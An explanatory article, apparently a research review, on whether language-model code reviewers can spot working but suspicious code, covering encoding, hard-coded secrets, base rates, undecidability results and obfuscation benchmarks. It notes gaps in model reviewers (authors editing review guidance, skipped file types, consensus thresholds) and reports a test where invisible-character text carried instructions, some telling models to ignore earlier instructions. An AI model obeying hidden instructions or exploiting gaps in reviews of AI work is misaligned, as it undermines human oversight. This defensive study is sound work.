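# Can language models reviewing code recognise suspicious code that works correctly?

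## What a model reviewer sees, and what makes working code suspicious

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Software teams have long used it to catch mistakes and keep code readable, and the reader is now often a language model. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, sells an AI assistant named Copilot. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site. AI companies also use such reviewers on their own code. OpenAI runs one on every change its staff propose, and Anthropic runs one on nearly every change, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

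Language models reviewing code mostly look for bugs. A harder case is code that works and passes every test but contains something a careful reader would question, such as an unreadable string that the program decodes and runs, or a password in the source. How well a model handles such code depends partly on what it is shown.

### From submission to merge

An online shop's product pages might, for example, need to show a small warning icon when stock runs low. The shop's code is kept in a repository, a shared store of all the project's files and their history. A developer writes the new code in a separate working copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request. This is a proposed change, with a title and a description, that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes the pull request as also being where developers discuss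 the change, ask for revisions and decide whether to accept it.

A model reviewer is a language model, alone or with search and other tools, that comments on, approves or rejects a code change. Like other reviewers, it mainly reads the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. It runs when somebody requests a review, or automatically if the team has set that up.

The diff alone is often not enough for a review, because the safety of an edited function can depend on which other parts of the program call it. Copilot can therefore search the whole repository. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes a routine in which the model starts from the diff, forms a specific question ("does any other page rely on the old behaviour?"), searches for the relevant names and file paths, and opens only the lines that answer it. GitHub's engineers arrived at this routine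 after giving the model tool instructions meant for a general coding assistant. With those instructions, the model browsed widely, and its reviews cost more and caught fewer issues. The new instructions cut the average cost by roughly 20% compared with the control, with no loss of quality. A model following this routine probably won't look at the code around a suspicious line unless the line first prompts a question.

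The model also receives the description and any written guidance the team keeps in the repository. GitHub notes that Copilot takes this guidance from the submitted branch, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore also edit the instructions for its review. Copilot skips lists of dependencies (the outside packages a project uses), log files and SVG images, so a team that relies on it needs another check for those files.

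Model reviewers mostly return comments on particular lines. Copilot also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to turn that assessment into an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires before merging. This option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new edit to the pull request cancels the approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The reviewer in Anthropic's *Code Review* neither approves nor blocks pull requests. Several agents each look for a different class of problem, a further step checks their findings against what the code does, and the remaining findings appear as comments in order of severity. Codex posts only issues from its two highest priority classes, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

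The absence of a comment from a model reviewer is therefore weak evidence that it noticed nothing. Copilot's cheapest tier gives the same change to four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them agree. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, notes that a bug only one reviewer spots can fall below the threshold. The filtering is useful because reviewers can raise false alarms. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a second look at a file outside the change showed that the app already handled the case.

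By default these products look mainly for bugs and security flaws. They make a functional judgement about whether the code works as it should. An intent judgement is about what the code is for and whether its stated purpose explains it. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built a reviewer to make intent judgements. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes this reviewer, a model that receives the diff along with context such as the author and the type of repository, and returns a verdict of benign or malicious with a written reason. Datadog's engineers wanted it because static analysers, which check source code without running it, mostly catch known bad patterns and can't assess intent.

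### Correct, vulnerable, malicious

Code is functionally correct when it does what the specification and the tests require, whatever else it does. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether accidental or deliberate. Malicious code is code written to cause harm, for instance to steal credentials, and its payload is the part that does the harm.

None of these properties determines the others, because correctness depends on what the team asked for, vulnerability on what an outsider could make the program do, and malice on what the author wanted. The shop's icon can illustrate most of the combinations.

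If the new code calls a function that no longer exists and no icon appears, the change is only broken. If the icon appears but the developer has left the stock database's password in the source, the change is correct but vulnerable, and not malicious. If the icon appears and the change also secretly sends each customer's login details to an outside server, the change is correct and malicious. It doesn't need a vulnerability, because the added code does the harm directly.

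A change can also be all three at once, when an author plants a flaw on purpose and the feature still works. Wang and colleagues built 208 such attacks in real projects. They kept an attack only if an exploit failed on the original code and succeeded on the altered code, and the project's relevant tests still passed on the altered code.

Malicious code can also be broken. Lamb and colleagues show their reviewer's verdict on a commit (a saved set of edits) from an attack on the software project Nx. The commit sent the token for publishing the project's packages to an outside address and then, by design, made the publishing job fail. A reviewer that checks only whether code works might have objected to this commit, but because the job failed rather than because the token was stolen.

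Accidental and planted vulnerabilities are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the code can be identical. A reviewer can flag the flaw in either case, but has to infer the author's intent from other evidence, such as the description, the author's history or the rest of the change.

### Four kinds of unreadable text

Much of what looks suspicious in a diff is text that a person can't read. Several methods produce such text, and all have ordinary uses.

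Encoding rewrites data in a form that anyone can reverse without a key. Base64 and hexadecimal are common examples. Many file formats and older systems accept only plain text, so a developer embedding an image in a web page or settings file first converts its bytes to letters and digits. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the internet standard on the subject, warns that encoding hides a password from view but does not keep it confidential, and that people have leaked passwords by assuming it does.

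Encryption also scrambles data reversibly, but only someone with the key can reverse it. Programs use it to protect stored passwords and private messages. A model reviewing code can in principle decode Base64 from the diff alone, but it can't read encrypted text unless it also has access to the key.

Minification tools strip spaces and comments from code and shorten names, so `function addTax(price, rate)` might become `function a(b,c)`. The program behaves as before, and web pages load faster because the download is smaller.

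Obfuscation deliberately makes code hard to read without changing what it does. Companies obfuscate programs to make copying harder or to stop customers from removing a licence check. Malware writers do it to hide the payload. Minified code can look much the same to a person, but minification is only meant to make the file smaller.

Base64 is simple enough to undo by hand. Its alphabet has 64 characters, A to Z, then a to z, then 0 to 9, then + and /, which stand for the numbers 0 to 63. Each character carries six binary digits. Ordinary text uses eight per letter, so four Base64 characters hold exactly three letters. One of Josefsson's test strings is `Zm9v`:

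```
Character     Z        m        9        v
Number        25       38       61       47
Six digits    011001   100110   111101   101111

In eights     01100110    01101111    01101111
Number        102         111         111
Letter        f           o           o
```

The string decodes to "foo", a word programmers use as a placeholder. When the data's length isn't a multiple of three bytes, one or two equals signs pad the end, which is why many Base64 strings end in `=`.

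Now compare two lines that might turn up in the shop's pull request, the first from a web page and the second from a program in the language Python:

```
<img src="data:image/png;base64,iVBORw0KGgo...">

exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoJ2hpJyk="))
```

The first line holds the icon. Every PNG image starts with the same few bytes, so its Base64 form always begins with `iVBORw0KGgo`, and the browser will treat the decoded data as a picture. In the second line, `b64decode` decodes the text and `exec` runs the result as a program. That program is `print('hi')`, which displays a greeting.

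Both lines contain Base64 and both are harmless, but only the second should worry a reviewer. The first sends the decoded data to an image viewer, which is ordinary, while the second executes it, so the diff contains a program that isn't shown in readable form. A developer who wanted to print a greeting could have written it in plain text. To judge intent, a reviewer has to notice this mismatch between the method and any plausible purpose.

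Encoded instructions in a program are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove that the program is malicious. Some cloud services, for example, take the start-up script for a new machine in Base64, so some legitimate programs encode instructions for another machine to run. Attackers use encoding too. Lamb and colleagues describe the 2025 breach of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects use in their automated builds. The attacker used Base64 to obscure the link to a malicious script, which took secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in its logs.

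### Passwords in the source

A hard-coded secret is a password, key or access token written directly into source code. It is number 798 in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. *CWE-798* describes two variants. In the inbound variant, the program checks logins against a fixed password, usually the same one in every installation. In the outbound variant, the program uses a fixed password to log in to another system.

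MITRE's first example is a line of Java that connects to a database as the user "scott" with the password "tiger". MITRE notes that the line "will run successfully", but anyone who can read the code has the password. Once the program has shipped, only a patch can change the login it uses.

Most such secrets are probably accidents or shortcuts. A developer tests with a real password and forgets to remove it, or another system requires a fixed password and the source file is the most convenient place to put it. MITRE gives no figure for how many are deliberate, but its list of known cases includes a backup product whose built-in credentials were in effect a back door. The remedy is much the same either way, since the team has to remove the secret from the code and replace it with a new one. A reviewer can therefore help without judging the developer's intent, which is much less true of the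 encoded program above.

Secret detection tends to combine pattern matching with language models. Many access tokens have a fixed format that a simple pattern can match, and GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) lists more than 500 types that Copilot finds this way. Copilot relies on language models to find secrets with no recognisable format, such as ordinary passwords.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

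A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch all malicious code by flagging everything. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pull requests, 20 of them malicious, a model reviewer that flagged every request would catch all 20 but also raise 980 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
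| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four measures summarise such a table:

- Recall is the share of bad cases that the reviewer flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the reviewer correctly passes: the average of 80% and 95%, or 87.5%.

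Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 94.7% here. A reviewer that passed every change without reading it would score higher, at 98%, because nearly all the changes are harmless. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as a coin toss, which is why Lamb and colleagues use the balanced figure. Unlike the other three measures, precision falls as malicious changes become rarer, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

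Precision is also easier to measure in daily use, because people can check each flagged case. Recall requires knowing about the cases that nobody flagged, so researchers usually measure it on collections where they already have the answers. Pogorelec reports that 75% of the comments from Copilot's middle tier pointed to real issues (precision), according to GitHub, which estimates that the tier caught 61% of the issues in its tests (recall). Those figures cover issues of every sort, most of them presumably honest mistakes, so they don't measure how often Copilot catches malicious code.

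## Why passing tests cannot settle what code is for

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the developer expects. The shop's developer might test the low-stock icon at stock levels of 0, 3 and 500, expecting it to appear in the first two cases. If the shop stores stock levels as 32-bit numbers, these tests cover only three of about 4.3 billion possible levels. Programmers can accept this because honest mistakes often affect whole ranges of inputs, so a few well-chosen values catch many of them. But an author who wants to do harm has no reason to make the harmful behaviour occur on the inputs being tested.

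Testing every stock level wouldn't solve the problem either. The version of the icon that also sends out customers' login details would pass every time, because the test checks only whether the icon appears. A test catches unwanted behaviour only if somebody thought to check for it. A test can also run too early. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), an early study of programs that spread by copying themselves into other programs, gives an example that does no damage until after 1984, so no test run before then would have shown the damage.

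### Two checks

Two checks make the point more exact. Let F(P) be 1 if the program P gives the expected result on every test, and 0 otherwise. Let O(P) be 1 if running P can cause some particular harm, such as login details leaving the shop, and 0 otherwise. Write S for the project before a change and S + Δ for the project after it. A malicious change that works satisfies three conditions:

```
F(S + Δ) = 1    the required functions work
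O(S)     = 0    the harm was not possible before
O(S + Δ) = 1    the harm is possible now
```

A program can meet both conditions because F depends only on a finite list of inputs and results, while O depends on something else the program can do. Adding the harmful behaviour to any program that passes the tests, while keeping its output correct, leaves F at 1 and makes O 1 as well. The tests can rule out the harm only if one of them checks for it.

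Wang and colleagues selected their attacks using conditions of this kind. They could write O because they had planted each harm themselves. A reviewer reading a stranger's pull request has the project's tests as F but no O. A general O that could find any harm in any program would help.

### What no program can decide

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no procedure can take an arbitrary program that lists numbers and always decide correctly whether its list has a given property. This holds for any property that some programs' lists have and others' lack. Rice also showed that it doesn't help to consider only programs that give an answer for every input.

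The theorem is about what a program does, not how its text looks. It is easy to check whether a file contains the word `exec`, but whether the program will ever send a password to an outside server is a question about behaviour, and similar proofs apply to it.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a proof for viruses that relies on an older result. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans's argument has four steps:

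1. Take any program P and redirect everything it writes to a throwaway copy of the files, so that P itself can't infect anything.
2. Add code at the end that infects a real file.
3. The combined program now behaves as a virus only if P stops, because otherwise the added code never runs.
4. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved no program can do in general.

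Cohen's proof is more direct. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Someone could write a program that runs D on its own code, then infects other files if D returns "not a virus" and does nothing if D returns "virus". Either result is wrong, so D can't be perfect. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several related problems that are also undecidable, including detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger, as in Cohen's date example.

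These proofs rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a detector could still be right about nearly all the programs it meets. Evans notes that the proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has, although checking every state of even a small computer is hopeless in practice. Rice remarks that special methods will exist for particular functions, and Cohen says that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. Cohen suggested accepting that a detector will flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses, in order to catch a large number of other viruses.

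A team reviewing code can also refuse code it can't follow and ask for something simpler, an option the proofs don't cover. It therefore doesn't have to classify every program that anyone could write. This policy causes some false alarms and annoys some developers. The theorems don't quantify how well a model could do under it with the code people actually submit, so that has to be measured by experiment.

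### What the theory of obfuscation proves

If programmers could make code truly unreadable, a reviewer would have little to go on. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) asked whether that is possible in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper. An obfuscated program meets their "virtual black box" standard if anything someone can efficiently work out from its text, they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice.

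They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. For the proof, they constructed a family of programs. Anyone who has the text of any program that does the same job as one of these, however scrambled, can quickly recover the original source, but someone who can only run the program can't recover it efficiently.

This is only mildly good news for reviewers. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and say that other methods of making programs unintelligible might exist. One weaker standard requires only that two programs of similar size that do the same job cannot be efficiently told apart once obfuscated. Cryptographers have since shown how to meet it from well-founded assumptions, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). The same paper reports that in one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program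 grew roughly as the original size to the power 10.92, later reduced to the power 5. Even at the power 5, ignoring constants, a program of size 1,000 would grow to a million billion. Newer constructions have different overheads, but a pull request containing code obfuscated with any of them would hardly look like an ordinary change.

Everyday obfuscation, by contrast, renames variables, encodes strings and adds useless code, and nobody has proved that these steps hide anything from a determined reader. Barak and colleagues reproduce a program that translates text into Morse code, a prize-winning entry in a contest for unreadable programs.

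A reviewer can't read an encrypted payload if the key isn't in the change. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages (code published for other programmers to use), describes one in which the attacker encrypted the malicious functions and used the description of the targeted package as the key, so the payload was readable only inside that target. A reviewer could still have asked why the package needed to run encrypted code.

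### Suspicion as odds

That question concerns evidence, and the usual way to weigh evidence is with odds. If 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, the odds that a given change is malicious are 1 to 9,999. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

```
odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of malicious changes with this evidence
                   ---------------------------------------------
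                   share of harmless changes with this evidence
```

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally common in both groups, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A ratio below 1 is reassuring.

Suppose a reviewer sees a Base64 string in the shop's pull request. The shares here are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Evidence | Malicious changes with it | Harmless changes with it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after |
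|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encoded string | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 to 3,333 |
| An encoded string that the program decodes and executes | 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | about 1 to 10 |

The encoded string alone triples the odds of malice, but the change is still almost certainly harmless, since developers often encode icons, fonts and test data. If the change also decodes the string and executes it, the probability of malice rises to about 9%. Fewer malicious changes do this than contain an encoded string, but it is much stronger evidence because harmless changes so rarely do it. The reviewer shouldn't multiply the two likelihood ratios together, because every change that decodes and executes an encoded string also contains one.

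At 9%, the sensible next step is to decode the string. The probability drops again if the decoded code prints a greeting, and rises steeply if it collects passwords and sends them to an unfamiliar address.

The share of malicious packages that disguise their code is hard to estimate because it varies so much between collections. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* found some form of obfuscation in 49% of its malicious packages, most often Base64 or hexadecimal encoding. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found it in only 7.87% of the packages it examined from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023), most of the 58 malicious packages didn't disguise their code, so readable code is only weak evidence that a package is safe.

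The likelihood ratio depends just as much on how often a feature appears in harmless code. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that many benign packages contain obfuscated code, network access and shell access (running operating-system commands). In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) measured how often several pattern-matching tools flagged malicious and benign packages. When they ran PyPI's own checks on installation scripts, the checks flagged 58.9% of malicious packages and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. When they ran the checks on all Python files, the checks flagged 85.7% of malicious packages and 94.2% of popular ones, a ratio of about 0.9. In that comparison, an alert was very slight evidence that a package was benign.

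Size probably explains much of this. The popular packages averaged about 115 Python files and the malicious ones about 8, so the popular ones had many more chances to contain something that looked suspicious. A call that suggests malice in an installation script can be ordinary in a large library. A reviewer that can consider where and why a call appears has an advantage over a plain pattern search.

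### When nearly everything is harmless

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Suppose again that 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, and that a reviewer has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million changes, 100 are malicious and the reviewer flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless changes, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but it raises the odds that a change is malicious from 1:9,999 to only about 1:111.

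People tend to find this surprising. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson's main conclusion for computer security is that the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, and the same holds in this example:

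| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms per million changes | False alarms per million changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, while each tenfold cut in false alarms improves it a lot.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the known rate for new packages on PyPI is higher. Vu and colleagues report about 20 removals a week among 20,000 releases, or 1 in 1,000. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that found 113 malicious packages among 64,348 uploads, about 1 in 570. Both figures exclude undetected malicious packages. But anyone can upload to PyPI, and malicious changes are presumably much rarer in a company where known colleagues write most of the code.

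Whether 0.9% precision is tolerable depends on volume. The PyPI administrators whom Vu and colleagues interviewed would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a false positive rate of 1%, 20,000 weekly releases would produce 200 false alarms, which would take more than three hours to review at a minute each. The administrators considered even 0.01% too high. At the same 1% rate, a team that submits 200 changes a week would see about two false alarms a week. If 1 in 10,000 changes were malicious, the team would receive one roughly once a year. Two false alarms a week seems a reasonable workload for catching it, provided the team still reads the alarms carefully after months of finding nothing.

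Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single detector for both kinds of user in *One Detector Fits All*. For PyPI, they set the false positive rate at 0.1%, and the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised 2.2 false alarms. For a company that wanted to monitor only the 1,596 packages it used, they allowed a rate of 10%, and the detector still raised little more than one false alarm a day.

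### Does intent lie in the code at all?

One might object that code doesn't reveal its author's intent, since two people can write the same line for different reasons. Cohen gives the example of a program that copies itself into other programs to compress them and save disk space, always asking permission first. It is a virus by Cohen's definition, and so is a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) when it compiles a new version of itself. Evans points out that a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages might be malware or an ad blocker that the computer's owner installed on purpose.

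The objection is right that code alone can't always show what it is for, and detectors do misjudge this. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a system that traces what Python packages can do and has a language model judge the result. It flagged 222 packages on PyPI, of which 10 were false alarms. In those 10 cases, the system correctly traced risky behaviour, but the behaviour was under the user's control. The model misjudged its purpose, sometimes calling it malware despite clear evidence of that control.

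Code is evidence of what its author wanted, because the author chose what to write. A reviewer can ask how likely an honest author with the stated purpose would be to write this code, and how likely a malicious one would be. An honest author would be very unlikely to write icon code that sends login details to an unknown server. The team should reject that code even if an honest developer copied it without understanding it, because customers' passwords are exposed either way.

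The objection is strongest for flaws that could be accidental or deliberate, when the code itself doesn't help show which. The most obvious other evidence is the author's description of the code. A malicious author can write as plausible a description as an honest one, so a good description should count for little on its own, though it does give the reviewer a specific claim to compare with the code.

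## Laboratory tests of whether models can read obfuscated and encoded code

A reviewer has to work out what a change does before comparing the change with its description. If the author has disguised part of the code, the reviewer has to notice the disguise, recover what the code does, and judge whether that is harmful.

To assess the line in the shop's pull request that decodes and executes a Base64 string, a reviewer has to notice that the string hides a program, work out that the program only prints a greeting, and judge that this does no harm.

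A reviewer can have one of these abilities without the others. It can notice an encrypted payload it cannot read, decode a string perfectly on request but never unasked, or flag code only because it looks strange. Most laboratory tests cover one of these abilities or test several without separating them.

### How a model meets an encoded string

Before a language model receives text, software splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of up to several characters. The model then predicts each next token from the ones before it. When a model without tools turns the Base64 string `Zm9v` into "foo", it uses patterns from its training, somewhat as it would to translate a French word, and runs no decoder. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, suggests that models learned to do this because many web pages contain Base64, and a model that can read it predicts those pages better.

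Memorising the encoded forms of common words only goes so far, because a word's encoding depends on where it starts:

```
Text      Base64
foo       Zm9v
xfoo      eGZvbw==
xyfoo     eHlmb28=
```

Each extra letter at the front shifts the later digits into different groups of six. Token boundaries may not match letter boundaries either. To decode a random string, a model has to do something like the actual calculation.

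A model that can run code has a much easier task because it can use a standard decoder, which decodes strings of any length exactly. Its success then depends on whether it does this without being asked. Decoding is safe because it only turns text into other text, but running the decoded program would set off any payload, so a reviewer should do that only on an isolated machine.

### How accurately models decode

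*Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, had models encode and decode 1,700 texts of 34 kinds, ranging from common words to long random keys. The models had no tools and had to answer without working through the problem first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the answers exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, got 65.8%. Most models were better at decoding than at encoding, and a reviewer only needs to decode.

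Longer random strings were much harder to decode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of those with about 130 characters and was the only model to decode any with about 800 or more. The smallest models decoded little beyond common words and technical phrases, which suggests that they relied mainly on memory.

Many of the wrong answers were close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises to 91.6% if answers at least 95% similar to the right text count as correct. A nearly correct decoding is usually enough to show that a string contains a program that downloads something, but not to check where the download comes from, because one wrong character in a web address can lead to a different site. In the tj-actions attack, the encoding hid a download link.

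Three other Claude models are missing from the results because they refused the task or safety filters blocked too many of their answers. A reviewer that refuses to decode a suspicious string is little help to the team, however capable it is.

All the models in that test are now out of date. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave encoded messages to three newer small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and between 53 and 55 of 56 hexadecimal ones. The researchers told the models which encoding to expect, and counted an answer as correct if its letters matched, ignoring capitalisation, digits and punctuation. This standard is lenient for code, where a single digit can change an address. The messages also came inside ordinary chatbot replies, so the result doesn't show how well these models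 would read a long encoded program. Still, larger models can presumably read simple encodings just as reliably.

### Encrypted text with the key beside it

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) tested harder disguises in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*. They hid an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, in each of 336 JavaScript programs, and disguised each program in 12 ways. They then asked five models whether each program contained an IP address and, if so, what the address was.

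Four of the models answered yes all or nearly all of the time when the address was in plain text or Base64. They did as well when the researchers renamed variables, added useless code or scrambled the program's structure. The fifth, Cohere's small Command-R7B, handled the simpler disguises but failed completely when the structure was scrambled.

When the address was encrypted, all five models' success rates fell almost to zero, even though each program contained both the key and the decryption routine. One of the two encryption methods was XOR, which combines each byte of the text with a byte of the key. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it, and the models had to answer without showing any working. A model with a code tool could run the program's own decryption routine. The result therefore probably reflects the lack of tools and working more than any difficulty in understanding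 the code. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, were also old, and Morales and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions have replaced some of them.

Gemini 1.5 Pro said yes as often as the best of the other models, but about 12% of the addresses it gave were wrong. Across all the tests, one incorrect address appeared 206 times. A model can apparently detect that something is hidden and then give false contents for it. Teams should use an ordinary decoder to check any decoded string they get from a model reviewer, which takes seconds.

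### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unlike a pull request, the prompts in these tests specified what the models should look for. A test with invisible characters gives some idea of how much that matters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, includes some characters that take up no space on the screen. They have ordinary uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, but someone can also use them to write a message that a person won't see and a model may receive as extra tokens.

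In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions of this sort in trivia questions. Each visible question had one answer, and the hidden text told the model to give a different one. Graves tried two invisible encodings on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, with and without a tool for running code, and with varying hints about the hidden text.

Without a tool or a hint, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Many of the failures without a hint therefore happened because the models did not check for hidden text, since the same models could decode it when given a hint. Which encoding a model could read also depended on the company that made it.

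The figures probably understate how often models decoded the hidden text, because a model can read an instruction without following it. Claude Opus 4 followed 32.0% of the hidden instructions with neutral wording but only 23.9% of those that told it to ignore its earlier instructions, though it could presumably read both kinds equally well. The grading had no category for reporting the hidden text without obeying it, which is what a good code reviewer would do. Graves's test also used trivia rather than code.

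Graves cites earlier work in which Boucher and Anderson used invisible control characters to conceal vulnerabilities in source code. A simple program can list every such character in a diff, so a team needn't rely on a model to spot them. Graves warns against deleting them all automatically, since that would break some emoji and Indic scripts.

Look-alike characters are visible but have different Unicode numbers from the letters they resemble, so software treats them as different text. Older models varied widely in how well they read text written in these characters. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) found that Llama-2 70B made comprehension errors on 31 of 38 character sets and GPT-4o made none, but the test did not use code.

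### Turning obfuscated programs back into readable ones

An obfuscated program has no single correct decoding, because the original names and comments may be permanently lost. Researchers therefore ask a model to rewrite the program in readable form, then check whether the new version behaves like the obfuscated one.

Chen, Jin and Lin (2025), in *JsDeObsBench*, applied seven kinds of obfuscation, alone and in combination, to 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming-contest problems, and asked six models to deobfuscate the resulting 36,260 programs. On average, 2.76% of the rewritten programs weren't valid JavaScript, and 37.40% failed the contest's test cases. Programs with disguised strings were the hardest, and programs that had only been compacted, much as a minifier does, were the easiest. Two conventional deobfuscation tools rarely broke a program, but the models simplified the code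 1.72 times as much as the tools did, by the paper's measure.

A readable rewrite that behaves differently from the original is risky in code review, because a person may trust it and stop looking. But a reviewer only needs to find the suspicious part, such as code that sends passwords to an outside server, and a flawed rewrite might still show that. The 37.40% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a reviewer would misjudge a program. It also comes from six models of GPT-4o's generation, of which GPT-4o was the best.

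*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes a similar test on code that a tool had reconstructed from compiled programs. When the obfuscation added branches that never run, Qwen2.5-Coder's rewrites raised the code's similarity in wording to the original from 33% to 49%, but the score for preserving the program's meaning rose only from 71.0% to 73.3%. When the obfuscation replaced simple operations with longer equivalents, neither score changed much. Qwen2.5-Coder is also an old model, but in both studies the rewrites improved readability more than accuracy.

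Combining a model with conventional tools may avoid this trade-off. Morales and colleagues describe CASCADE, a system Google uses in production that pairs Gemini with compiler-based code analysis. It was almost perfect at detecting the helper functions that obfuscators add to a program, and it recovered thousands of disguised strings with high accuracy.

### Finding flaws in obfuscated code

Other studies obfuscate code with a known vulnerability and test whether a model can still find the flaw, without asking it to rewrite the code. The flaws are mostly honest mistakes, so these tests measure whether models can spot faults in obfuscated code, not whether they can judge the intent behind it.

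*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. It sorted 19 obfuscation techniques into three classes. Layout techniques mainly change the names, comments, formatting and choice of language features. Data-flow techniques change how the program stores and writes its values, and control-flow techniques change the structure of its steps. A model succeeded if it reported the right type of vulnerability.

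| Language | Found in the original | Lost after obfuscation | Gained after obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The first column gives the average detection rate across the 15 models. The other two compare each model's answers on an original file and an obfuscated version of it, and give the share of all comparisons in which the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

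Total detections fell only slightly, but many individual verdicts changed. The models originally found few flaws in C, C++ and Python, so the detections they lost were roughly half of the original ones. New detections replaced most of those lost.

The effect of obfuscation depends heavily on the technique. In C code, DeepSeek-R1 found 29% of the flaws in the original files, 35% after comments were removed, and 5% after the most disruptive control-flow technique. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps because it removes misleading surface cues and lets the model focus on the logic. A reassuring comment might be one such cue. Chance probably also explains some of the gains, since a model that is unsure about a file may change its verdict after any rewording. The researchers used GPT-4o to obfuscate the code, and it may have altered or removed some flaws by mistake.

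When the researchers counted any reported vulnerability as a detection, right or wrong, obfuscation often appeared to improve detection. Qwen2.5-14B's score on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after one layout change. But every file in the study contained a flaw, so a model that flagged all strange-looking code would have scored 100%, and the researchers could not measure false alarms on harmless code.

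Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, both running on versions of GPT-5. They chose 40 files where obfuscation had most changed the other models' verdicts. The agents generally found more flaws than the models did on their own, but still struggled with the most drastic techniques. The paper is inconsistent about how much obfuscation affected the agents, describing them as substantially more robust than ordinary models in one place and almost identical to them in another. In one case, Copilot running on DeepSeek-V3 noticed that the code was obfuscated but missed the vulnerability. Nearly all the models in the study have since been superseded.

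### More suspicion, not more skill

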